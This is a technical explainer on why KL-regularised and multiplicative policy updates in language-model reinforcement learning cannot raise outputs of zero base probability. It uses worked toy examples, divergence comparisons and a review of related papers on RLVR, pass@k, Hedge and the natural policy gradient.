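# Why KL-regularised and multiplicative policy updates stay within the base policy's support, and what this means for new capabilities

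## What does it mean to stay within a policy's support?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its outputs with a reward function and making the high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and much of these models' recent progress in mathematics and programming depends on it.

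The support of a model's distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. Many RL updates, at least in their idealised form, multiply the probability of each output by a factor that depends on its reward. An output with probability zero stays at zero, so these updates cannot expand the support. Since 2025, researchers have disputed how much this limits what RL can add to a language model.

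### Policies, rewards and updates

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A language model's output is a whole response, built one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The base policy, written q, is the model before the RL stage under discussion, and it may already have had further training after pre-training. For example, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses purely pre-trained models as the base for mathematics, but models already trained to follow instructions as the base for programming.

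The reward is a number assigned to a response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward, typically 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't give the model a correct response to copy. Training is on-policy when the responses come from the policy being updated, so an on-policy learner gets feedback only on responses it already produces.

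Policy-gradient methods use sampled responses to estimate which change in the model's parameters would raise the average reward, then take a step in that direction. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between sampling from the policy and taking several optimisation steps on the samples. Its clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability too far in one round. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, so it does not need the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

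Both methods often include a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, commonly the base policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a weight β. For a policy p and a base policy q,

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)),

which is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the policies are identical. It is infinite if p gives any probability at all to an output that q excludes.

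### One prompt with four answers

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible answers, with the following probabilities under the base policy.

| Answer | Correct? | Reward | Probability under q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 0.08 |
| B | yes | 1 | 0.02 |
| C | no | 0 | 0.90 |
| D | yes | 1 | 0 |

The support of q is A, B and C. A single sample from q is correct with probability 0.10. D would earn the same reward as A or B, but q never produces it.

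In a GRPO update with a group of eight responses, all eight are C with probability 0.9⁸, about 0.43. Every reward then equals the group average, so every response has an advantage (its reward relative to the group) of zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL term still has a gradient. The same happens when all eight are correct. If one response is A and the other seven are C, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so A has an advantage of about 2.6 and each C about −0.38, and the update makes A more likely and C less likely. It does not directly change B's probability, because B is not in this group, and D will not be in any group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per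 prompt than PPO, since a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt.

The KL penalty also treats D differently from the other answers. A new policy with probabilities 0.40 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.50 for C makes both correct answers five times as likely, and its divergence from q is about 0.51 in natural logarithms. Moving 0.01 of probability from C to D adds the term 0.01 · log(0.01/0) to the sum. This term is infinite, so no finite reward can offset it when β is above zero. The policy that best trades reward against this penalty therefore leaves D at zero. It multiplies each q(y) by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales.

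Researchers usually test what a policy can produce by sampling from it many times. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For independent samples from q, pass@k equals 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.10 for one sample, 0.57 for eight and 0.999 for 64. If D were the only correct answer, pass@k would be zero for every k.

On real models the success probability is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use a better estimator: draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all k-sized subsets that contain at least one of them,

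1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in ten samples, half of all subsets of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.50, while the simpler formula gives 0.41. Single-sample success can vary enormously between problems. For three programming problems that Chen and colleagues show, their 12-billion-parameter Codex model succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.005 a user who samples once will almost always see a failure, and one who samples a hundred times has a chance of about 39 per cent of seeing a success.

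### Support and effective support

Answer D is an idealisation. A neural language model computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Because an exponential is never zero, a model with finite scores gives positive probability to every finite response that the generation rules permit, as *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

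In this exact sense, a language model's support includes nearly every possible response, and so does the support of a network with random weights. A policy that picks uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produces any particular 100-token response with a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰. That response is in the support, but nobody will ever sample it. Being in the support therefore isn't enough to count as an ability, because untrained networks would then have every ability.

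We therefore also need the notion of effective support, which is the set of outputs whose probability exceeds a stated threshold under stated decoding settings. With a threshold of 0.05, the effective support of q in the example is A and C; with a threshold of 0.01, it also includes B. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole questions, calling a question accessible if the total probability of all correct responses exceeds the threshold. The checker accepts both A and B, so the example prompt is accessible at any threshold below 0.10.

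Effective support depends on the decoding settings, so a claim about it means little without them. Many evaluations use a temperature below 1, which sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. They then apply top-p truncation, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their total reaches p. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If the four answers were single tokens, this temperature would raise C from 0.90 to about 0.98, and truncation would then remove every other answer. The policy would never produce A or B, even though they have a combined probability of 0.10 in the model. The effect is seldom this stark in practice, because real responses run to thousands of tokens and truncation acts on each one separately.

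Sampling cannot show that an output has probability zero. If D is the only correct answer to a prompt and a policy gives it a probability of one in a million, a run of 8,192 samples will still contain no D about 99.2 per cent of the time, so the policy will usually look the same as one that gives D probability zero. Wu and colleagues give a general bound, under which 8,192 independent failures show with 95 per cent confidence only that the success probability is below about 0.00037, or 1 in 2,700. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, makes the same point and therefore uses "effective" support, which depends on the sampling budget and the decoding policy.

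In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) write of going beyond the base model's support, but they count a response as supported only if its probability shrinks no faster than polynomially with its length. A response can therefore have positive probability and still be outside the support in their sense.

### The dispute of 2025 and the claims inside it

By early 2025 RLVR had become central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Many researchers expected it to teach language models new ways of reasoning, just as RL had led game-playing systems to discover strategies that no human had taught them. In April Yue and colleagues disputed this, reporting that trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that the reasoning abilities of the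 trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". On this view RLVR sharpens a model by concentrating probability on good answers that the model could already give.

Others found evidence that RL can extend what a model can do. Liu and colleagues argued in ProRL, their work on prolonged training, that RL can substantially widen the range of problems a model solves in domains where the base model was weak. Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions separately and reported that RL then taught it to apply one to the result of the other.

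People often treat three different claims as one: that an output of probability zero stays at zero, that a model does not learn an output too rare to be sampled, and that RL adds no new capability.

Under certain assumptions, it is a theorem that an output with probability zero stays at zero. This holds for the best policy under a KL penalty, because giving such an output any positive probability would make the penalty infinite. It also holds for updates that multiply probabilities by finite factors. The theorem does not directly apply to a response to which the base model gives a probability of one in a billion, because it does not rule out multiplying that probability by a billion.

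Whether a model can learn an output it rarely samples depends on the sampling budget and the training method. Suppose the correct responses to a prompt have a total probability of 1 in 10,000. A GRPO group of 64 responses has about a 0.6 per cent chance of containing a correct one, so a run that visits the prompt once will almost certainly learn nothing from it. A run that visits it a thousand times should sample several correct responses, even if the policy does not improve between visits.

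The type of reward matters too. For a simplified linear model of text generation, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that when training rewards only the finished response, the number of reward queries needed can grow exponentially with the response's length. The number grows only linearly with a process reward, which tells the learner after each token whether the response is correct so far. For example, if a response has ten tokens with ten options for each, finding it by guessing the whole response at once may take ten billion guesses, but finding it with feedback after each token takes at most a hundred.

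Whether RL adds a new capability depends on what counts as one. Suppose training moves the example policy to 0.80 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.01 for C. The support has not changed, and D is still at zero. Single-attempt accuracy has risen from 10 to 99 per cent, while pass@64 has barely changed because it was already 0.999. The model has gained a capability if the term means reliable performance, but it already had that capability if success within 64 attempts is enough. D doesn't matter under either definition, because the model can solve the problem by giving A.

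Yue and colleagues use the second kind of definition, with k in the hundreds or low thousands for most of their tests. They concede that even uniform sampling would produce a correct response if k were astronomically large, so they base their argument on the base models' success at practical sampling budgets. That is a reasonable choice, but it makes the boundary of a model's capability depend on the sampling budget, unlike the boundary of its support. Qu goes further and calls the question whether RL creates new capabilities "ill-posed when asked in the abstract". He would ask instead what training can do from a given starting point, which depends on how often the base model already produces complete solutions and on whether it can carry out the separate steps a solution needs.

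## What does the best KL-regularised policy look like?

Take one prompt, and let π be the policy to be chosen and r(y) the reward for output y. With β above zero, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π||q).

The best policy is the distribution over outputs that maximises J, whether or not a neural network could represent it or training could find it.

### Deriving the optimum

If the reward is bounded, as a reward of 0 or 1 is, then any policy π that gives probability to an output q excludes has J(π) = −∞, as with answer D. The base policy has a higher J, because KL(q||q) is zero and J(q) is therefore its expected reward, which is finite. So any policy that maximises J must stay within the support of q.

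To find the best of the remaining policies, define the exponential tilt of q,

π\*(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for every output in the support of q,

r(y) = β · log(π\*(y)/q(y)) + β · log Z.

Now substitute this expression for r(y) in J. The terms in log q cancel, leaving

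J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π||π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are identical. So π\* is the only policy that maximises J.

Dymetman (2026) proves the result this way in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory. Neither the formula nor the proof is new. Published versions often omit the first step, which deals with outputs that q excludes. Dymetman assumes that q gives every output a positive probability, and Wu and colleagues compare only policies that already stay within q's support. The infinite penalty justifies that restriction, because a policy that goes outside q's support cannot be optimal.

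In the example with four answers, A, B and D have reward 1 and C has reward 0. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is about 7.39 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one.

| Answer | Probability under q | After multiplying by exp(r/β) | Probability under the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.591 | 0.361 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.148 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.549 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column sums to 1.639, which is Z. D has the same factor as A and B, 7.39, but its base probability is zero, so their product is zero.

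The tilt scores J = 0.247, against 0.10 for the base policy. The policy with probabilities 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50 for A, B and C comes close, at 0.245. A policy that is always correct, with 0.80 on A and 0.20 on B, scores only −0.15, because at this β its divergence of 2.30 gives a penalty of 1.15, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1.

### Odds, ratios and pass@k

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let c be the base policy's total probability of a correct answer. Before rescaling, the tilt multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the others unchanged, so it multiplies the odds of a correct answer, c/(1 − c), by exp(1/β). In the example, the odds rise from about 0.11 to 0.82, and accuracy rises from 10 to 45 per cent. Accuracy would reach 86 per cent with β = 0.25 and 99.96 per cent with β = 0.1.

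The same β therefore has very different effects on different prompts. Dymetman calculates that an accuracy of 90 per cent requires a β of 0.23 if the base policy is right 10 per cent of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. He suggests choosing the target accuracy and deriving β from it, which requires first estimating c from samples.

If the reward scores all correct answers equally, the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratios between them do not change. A is still four times as likely as B after the tilt. If two answers differ in reward by 0.1, for instance because one gets a bonus for brevity, the tilt multiplies their ratio by exp(0.1/β) in favour of the higher-scoring answer. This factor is about 1.2 at β = 0.5 and 7.4 at β = 0.05.

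*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares this optimum with that of self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is given a correct response and acts as the teacher. The best self-distilled policy multiplies q by a factor that depends on how much the demonstration raises a response's probability. Two correct responses can therefore receive different factors, and the one that resembles typical demonstrations tends to get the larger factor. In a toy problem with 100 actions and two separate, equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept both regions whenever β was above zero. At every β tested, self-distillation ended up in the region that the base policy slightly favoured.

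The tilt also cannot lower pass@k. It raises the single-sample success probability from c to a larger c′, so 1 − (1 − c′)ᵏ is at least as large as 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ for every k. In the example, pass@8 rises from 0.57 to 0.99. Wu and colleagues state the result for independent samples taken directly from the base and tilted policies, with each question tilted separately. Trained models often lose pass@k at large k, as later evidence will show. These losses must come from differences between real training and the ideal, such as parameters shared between questions, an optimiser that stops away from the optimum, or a missing KL penalty.

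The tilt can expand the effective support without changing the exact support. Suppose c is 0.0002 and the threshold for calling a question accessible is 0.001. At β = 0.5, the tilt raises the success probability to about 0.0015, which makes the question accessible.

### Entropy can rise

Entropy, the average of −log π(y) over outputs y drawn from π, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Rewarding correct answers need not reduce entropy. The July 2025 version of *The Invisible Leash?* stated the contrary as a theorem, that any RLVR update lowers entropy unless the reward is constant across the support, in which case entropy stays the same.

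The theorem is false, and the paper's current version contains a counterexample. Wu and colleagues take a base policy that gives probability 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to a correct one, and choose β (about 0.455) so that the tilt multiplies the odds of the correct answer by nine. Each answer then has probability 0.5, and entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers. Applying the same tilt again raises the correct answer's probability to 0.9, and entropy falls back to 0.325.

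In the four-answer example, the base policy nearly always gives C, which is wrong, so shifting probability to other answers raises entropy from 0.38 to 0.91 at β = 0.5. As β shrinks further, entropy peaks at about 0.97 near β = 0.37 and then falls towards 0.50. It stays above 0.38 because the new policy divides its answers between A and B. On a prompt that the base policy usually gets right, the tilt will more often lower entropy.

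### When β approaches zero

As β approaches zero, exp(1/β) grows without limit and the total probability of the incorrect answers approaches zero. The ratios between the correct answers' probabilities stay fixed. The tilt therefore approaches q conditioned on correctness, which is q with the incorrect answers removed and the rest rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, this limit is 0.80 for A, 0.20 for B, and zero for C and D.

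If β is exactly zero, the objective is just the expected reward, and every policy that is always correct scores 1. Always answering A is optimal, as is always answering B or tossing a coin between them. Always answering D is also optimal, because the penalty that ruled it out is gone. The proof that the optimum stays within the support requires β to be above zero.

Some RLVR recipes leave the KL term out. The July 2025 version of *The Invisible Leash?* described such training as the limit in which β approaches zero, and concluded that it leads to q conditioned on correctness. Dymetman distinguishes this limit from the case where β is exactly zero. Conditioning q on correctness gives the always-correct policy closest to q in KL divergence, so it scores higher on the objective than every other always-correct policy for any positive β, however small. When β is zero, all always-correct policies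 score equally, and the result depends on where training starts and how the updates move the policy, which the next section covers.

The preference is also weak when β is small but nonzero. At β = 0.01, q conditioned on correctness scores J = 0.9770, and a policy that always answers A scores 0.9747. Keeping B raises J by only about 0.002, so a slight gain in accuracy elsewhere would outweigh it.

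Dymetman shows what this can do when the model cannot represent the ideal policy. His toy model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an output is correct if the first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible outputs are correct. The base policy is correct about 35 per cent of the time. He then restricts the trained policy so that its last token can depend only on the middle one, which makes repeating a single token throughout the easiest way to be correct. At β = 0.2, the best policy he found by gradient ascent put 97 per cent of its probability on the three outputs made of one repeated token. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on just one of them. Conditioning the base policy on correctness would have left about 49 per cent on the six correct outputs with a different middle token, which both trained policies rarely produced.

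No probability in this experiment reaches exactly zero, so the support stays intact while the effective support shrinks. The restriction on the model is only part of the cause. When Dymetman removed it, so that the model could represent the ideal policy, the policy still collapsed at small β under exact gradient ascent from the base policy. The toy model is far simpler than a language model, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction for larger models. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can lose correct answers that the ideal policy for the same objective would keep.

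### The base policy as a prior

The tilt has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence from the reward, and the tilt as the posterior. Only the ratios between the exp(r(y)/β) terms matter, since rescaling removes any common factor. At β = 0.5, the reward is evidence of about 7.4 to 1 for each correct answer over each incorrect one.

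In this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. A heavy penalty makes the update modest, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes, and a light one brings it close to conditioning on a fact. Because D has a prior of zero, no amount of evidence can raise its probability.

Korbak and colleagues argue that this view separates the question of which distribution to aim for from the question of how to approximate it. Training is one way to approximate it, and another is to sample from the base policy and discard some of the samples. In the example, keeping every correct answer and keeping each incorrect one with probability exp(−1/β), about 0.135, yields exactly the tilted distribution at β = 0.5. Discarding every incorrect answer yields q conditioned on correctness, at an average of ten draws for each answer kept. Someone who can check answers can therefore reproduce the ideal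 result of KL-regularised RL by filtering the base model's outputs. In the ideal case, training removes the need to generate the samples that filtering would discard.

The Bayesian interpretation describes the optimal policy but explains less about how training reaches it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why, as other researchers had found, expected reward in RL from human feedback grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The interpretation also offers little guidance on choosing β.

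### Other divergences

The first step of the proof relied on a particular property of KL(π||q), the infinite penalty for probability outside the support of q. Other measures of distance between policies do not all share it. Many of them are f-divergences, which apply a convex function f to the ratio π(y)/q(y) and average the result over q. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, write the definition with a separate term for outputs where q is zero:

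D(π||q) = Σ q(y) · f(π(y)/q(y)) + f′(∞) · π(outputs where q is zero).

The sum covers only outputs in the support of q. The number f′(∞) is the slope that f approaches for very large ratios, and it acts as a charge for each unit of probability outside the support. For KL(π||q) the charge is infinite. For KL(q||π), the same divergence with its arguments reversed, it is zero. (Papers disagree about which of the two is the "reverse" KL, so it is safer to write out the arguments.)

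Suppose that the penalty is β · KL(q||π) and D is the only correct answer. A, B and C then have equal rewards, so the best policy keeps their proportions, moves some probability m to D and scales the rest by 1 − m. Its expected reward is m and its divergence is −log(1 − m), so the objective is

m + β · log(1 − m).

The objective's derivative is zero at m = 1 − β. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives D a probability of 0.9, even though the base policy gives it zero. With the KL divergence in the other order, D's probability would stay at zero.

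An on-policy learner that starts from q would still never find this optimum, because it never samples D. The choice of divergence affects only where the optimum lies, and the penalty does not help the learner reach it, because it pulls the policy towards answers q already gives.

The order of the arguments in the KL term matters for rare answers as well as impossible ones. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum under KL(q||π) for a q that is positive everywhere. The best policy multiplies q(y) by β/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This implies that when the reward is 0 or 1 and only one answer is correct, the policy gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − β, however rare it is under q. If q gives the correct answer D a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1, the optimum under KL(q||π) raises it to 0.90, while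 the optimum under KL(π||q) raises it to 0.022. A learner sampling from q would still need about a million samples, on average, to see D once.

When the base policy q already succeeds more often, KL(π||q) can instead allow higher accuracy than KL(q||π). *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for the best accuracy under each. For a base accuracy of 10 per cent and β = 0.1, they yield 91 per cent under KL(q||π) and 99.96 per cent under KL(π||q). The first figure is lower because KL(q||π) heavily penalises π for assigning low probability to answers that q often gives, including wrong ones.

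Experiments disagree on which order is better, and they measure different things. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better mathematical results with KL(π||q) and suggests that KL(q||π) kept entropy too high. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, and measured how much mathematical ability survived. It scored ability before chat training as 100 and ability after chat training without a penalty as 0. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, KL(q||π) scored 73 and KL(π||q) scored 26. The corresponding scores were 71 and 68 for the 0.6-billion model, and 45 and −340 for the 4-billion model, although this scale exaggerates differences when unpenalised training does little damage. Neither experiment tested whether a model could learn an answer that its base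 never gave.

*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) lists Pearson's chi-squared divergence, for which f(t) = (t − 1)², as having an infinite penalty outside the support. It therefore also keeps D at zero, but its optimum multiplies probabilities by a factor that is linear in the reward. In the original example, with A and B correct and β = 0.5, it multiplies their probabilities by 1.9 and C's by 0.9, so accuracy reaches only 19 per cent. At β = 0.05, the factor for C falls to zero. With KL(π||q), the factor is exponential, so it stays positive for any positive β. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) points out that the linear rule is close to the exponential one when the policy changes little.

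Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Moving probability m to D changes the total variation by m, so the penalty is βm and the gain in reward is m. If D is the only correct answer, the best policy moves all the probability to D when β is below 1 and none when β is above 1. If A and B are also correct, moving probability from a wrong answer to any of the three has the same effect on the objective, so the ratio between A and B is no longer fixed.

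The table compares these divergences and the Jensen–Shannon divergence when D is the only correct answer and β is 0.1. Its last column applies to rewards in general.

| Penalty | Charge for probability outside q's support | Best probability for D | Can the optimum remove an answer that q gives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π\|\|q) | infinite | 0 | no |
| Chi-squared | infinite | 0 | yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | log 2, about 0.69 | 0.99995 | no |
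| Total variation | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| KL(q\|\|π) | 0 | 0.90 | no |

The optimal policy can give probability to an answer outside the base policy's support only if the slope of f stays bounded as the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the base policy's grows. If the slope falls to minus infinity as this ratio approaches zero, the optimal policy keeps every answer in the support. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) classes forward and reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence as "barrier functions", and excludes chi-squared and total variation.

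General formulas for the optimal policy can hide whether it can gain answers that q never produces. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) both derive such formulas assuming that q is positive everywhere, which rules out answers like D. Under the same assumption, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that switching to one of several other divergences is equivalent to keeping KL(π||q) and transforming the reward. This equivalence fails for an answer with zero probability under q, because no finite reward under KL(π||q) could give D the probability of 0.9 that it receives under KL(q||π).

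## Why does a multiplicative update keep a zero at zero?

Training changes the current policy step by step and may stop far from any optimum. An answer with probability zero can stay at zero throughout, even when the objective has no KL penalty, because a multiplicative update multiplies each answer's current probability by some factor.

### The exponentiated-gradient step

Let pₜ be the policy after t steps, with p₀ = q. Each output y has a gain gₜ(y), the rate at which the objective increases with the probability of y. When the objective is the expected reward, Σ p(y) · r(y), the gain is r(y).

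The policy with the largest linear gain puts all its probability on the best outputs, so an update rule needs some penalty for moving too far at once. Exponentiated gradient uses the KL divergence from the current policy. It chooses the policy p that maximises

Σ p(y) · gₜ(y) − (1/η) · KL(p||pₜ),

where the step size η is positive and a larger η means a weaker penalty. This is the KL-regularised objective J with pₜ in place of q, gₜ in place of r and 1/η in place of β. The derivation of the optimum for J therefore carries over, and the best p is an exponential tilt of the current policy:

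pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) · exp(η · gₜ(y)) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ makes the probabilities sum to one. The name comes from the gradient's place in the exponent. In the example with four answers, a step of η = 0.3 multiplies the probabilities of the correct answers by about 1.35 before rescaling, and the policy moves from (0.08, 0.02, 0.90, 0) to (0.104, 0.026, 0.870, 0).

We can prove by induction that the support never changes. The first policy, p₀, is q itself, so the two have the same support. Now suppose that pₜ has the same support as q. If y is outside that support, pₜ(y) is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a finite number and divided by the positive number Zₜ. If y is inside the support, pₜ₊₁(y) is a product of positive numbers divided by Zₜ, so it is positive. Therefore pₜ₊₁ has the same support as q, and so does every later policy.

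The proof requires only that the gains and step size be finite. The gains can change from step to step, contain errors or come from a few samples. A reward of 1,000 for D would multiply its probability by e³⁰⁰, about 10¹³⁰, and the result would still be zero.

Adding a penalty β · KL(p||q) to the objective does not change this. Inside the support, the gain becomes r(y) − β · log(pₜ(y)/q(y)), up to a constant, and the update becomes

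pₜ₊₁(y) ∝ pₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · q(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · r(y)).

For ηβ between 0 and 1, this update takes a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the base policy, then reweights it towards higher reward. Both policies give D zero probability, so their average does too.

### Repeated steps and a moving reference

Without the extra penalty, the factors from successive steps multiply. After T steps the policy is proportional to q(y) · exp(η · Σ gₜ(y)), summed over the steps. If the rewards stay fixed, the exponent is ηT · r(y), so T steps of size η give the same policy as one tilt of the base policy with β = 1/(ηT). For example, ten steps of size 0.2 give the tilt at β = 0.5, which has an accuracy of 45 per cent.

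Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty, even if the objective has none. As T grows, the equivalent β approaches zero and the policy approaches q conditioned on correctness, which gives A a probability of 0.80 and B a probability of 0.20. C's probability shrinks towards zero but never reaches it in a finite number of steps.

Some training recipes keep a KL penalty but periodically replace the reference with the latest policy. This lets a rare answer grow more than a fixed reference with the same β would allow, but an answer with zero probability at the start stays at zero. Suppose each round reaches its optimum at β = 0.5 and the resulting policy becomes the next reference. Accuracy rises from 10 per cent to 45, 86, 98 and 99.7 per cent over four rounds, whereas with a fixed reference it would stay at 45. The four rounds together equal a single tilt with β = 0.125. But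 the first round leaves D at zero, so the second round's reference also gives D zero probability, and moving probability to D again carries an infinite penalty. The same argument applies in every later round.

GRPO complicates this by rescaling rewards using the current policy's results. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses repeated GRPO rounds in which the weights on correct and incorrect responses depend on the previous policy's success rate. It derives a recursion for each round's success probability in terms of the previous round's, and its theorem assumes that the reference policy's success probability is above zero. If D is the only correct answer in the example, that assumption fails and every advantage is zero.

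### Where the rule comes from

*Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors* (Kivinen and Warmuth, 1997) introduced exponentiated gradient for a learner that predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, sees the true value, and adjusts the weights. Each adjustment was meant to correct the latest error while preserving what the learner already knew, so Kivinen and Warmuth chose the new weights to minimise the distance from the old weights plus η times the loss. Using squared Euclidean distance gives ordinary gradient descent, while using KL divergence gives exponentiated gradient.

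The choice between gradient descent and exponentiated gradient matters most when few inputs are relevant. Suppose one of 1,000 inputs, each either 1 or −1, predicts the outcome perfectly. With well-chosen settings, the bound on total squared error is 1,000 for gradient descent but only about 15 for a version of exponentiated gradient that allows negative weights. Gradient descent has the better bound when all the inputs matter about equally. Kivinen and Warmuth assume that every weight is positive, so their analysis doesn't cover zero weights.

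In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1997) describe a gambler who divides his stake among friends according to how well each has been doing. Their algorithm, Hedge, multiplies each friend's weight by β raised to the power of that friend's latest loss, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and is not the KL weight. A friend's final weight is therefore the starting weight times a factor that depends only on total loss. They call the starting weights a "prior" over the options and allow some of them to be zero, in which case those weights stay at zero.

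Their bound on the gambler's loss contains the negative logarithm of the best-performing friend's starting weight. If that friend never loses and the number is 0.5, the gambler's total loss is at most 7.8 for a starting weight of 0.02 and 27.6 for a starting weight of one in a million. At a starting weight of zero the bound is infinite, which doesn't by itself prove that the gambler does badly. But the formula for the final weight shows that he never backs this friend, whatever the results.

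The gambler in this problem sees every friend's result, including those of friends he did not back. Hedge would keep D at zero even if the learner saw D earn the full reward at every step. An on-policy language model has an additional problem, because it never samples D and so never learns D's reward. Giving the model that information would solve the sampling problem, but multiplying D's probability of zero would still leave it at zero.

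In their survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) trace the same idea in machine learning to Littlestone's Winnow algorithm and its generalisation, Weighted Majority, and find similar algorithms in game theory and optimisation. Their main version replaces the exponential factor with a linear one, 1 + η · g for a gain g. They require gains between −1 and 1 and a step size η of at most one half, so the factor is always positive and the same induction applies.

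Arora and colleagues also compare the algorithm with any fixed distribution over the options. Their bound on the algorithm's shortfall contains the KL divergence of that distribution from the starting one, divided by η. This divergence is infinite if the distribution gives D any probability, so the bound gives no guarantee about how the algorithm compares with a policy outside the starting support. The problem doesn't arise in their basic setting, because the algorithm starts with equal weights to reflect complete ignorance, but RL on a language model starts from an already very uneven policy.

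### The natural policy gradient

The multiplicative update entered reinforcement learning through the natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001. Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the parameters move, but the same movement can change the policy greatly in one region of parameter space and barely in another. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how quickly the policy's distribution changes with the parameters.

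A tabular policy has a separate adjustable score for every output and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. For a single prompt, the ordinary gradient for the score of y is p(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The Fisher correction cancels the factor p(y), so the score of y rises by η · (r(y) − r̄). Softmax exponentiates the scores, so p(y) is multiplied by exp(η · (r(y) − r̄)) before rescaling. Rescaling cancels the average reward, which is the same for every output, and leaves the exponentiated-gradient update.

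*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, in tasks with many decisions, the natural policy gradient is identical to multiplicative weights at each decision, with each action's advantage as its gain. In a language model, each decision is the choice of the next token given the prompt and the tokens so far. If a tabular policy gives a token probability zero after a particular sequence of tokens, the update keeps it at zero, so every response that continues the sequence with that token also stays at zero.

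In *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, Barua and Khodadadian (2026) state that the update "preserves the support of the current policy" for every finite step size. They start from a uniform policy, so every action keeps a positive probability, and they prove that the method then finds a near-optimal policy from a limited number of samples. No such guarantee could hold if the starting policy gave every good action zero probability.

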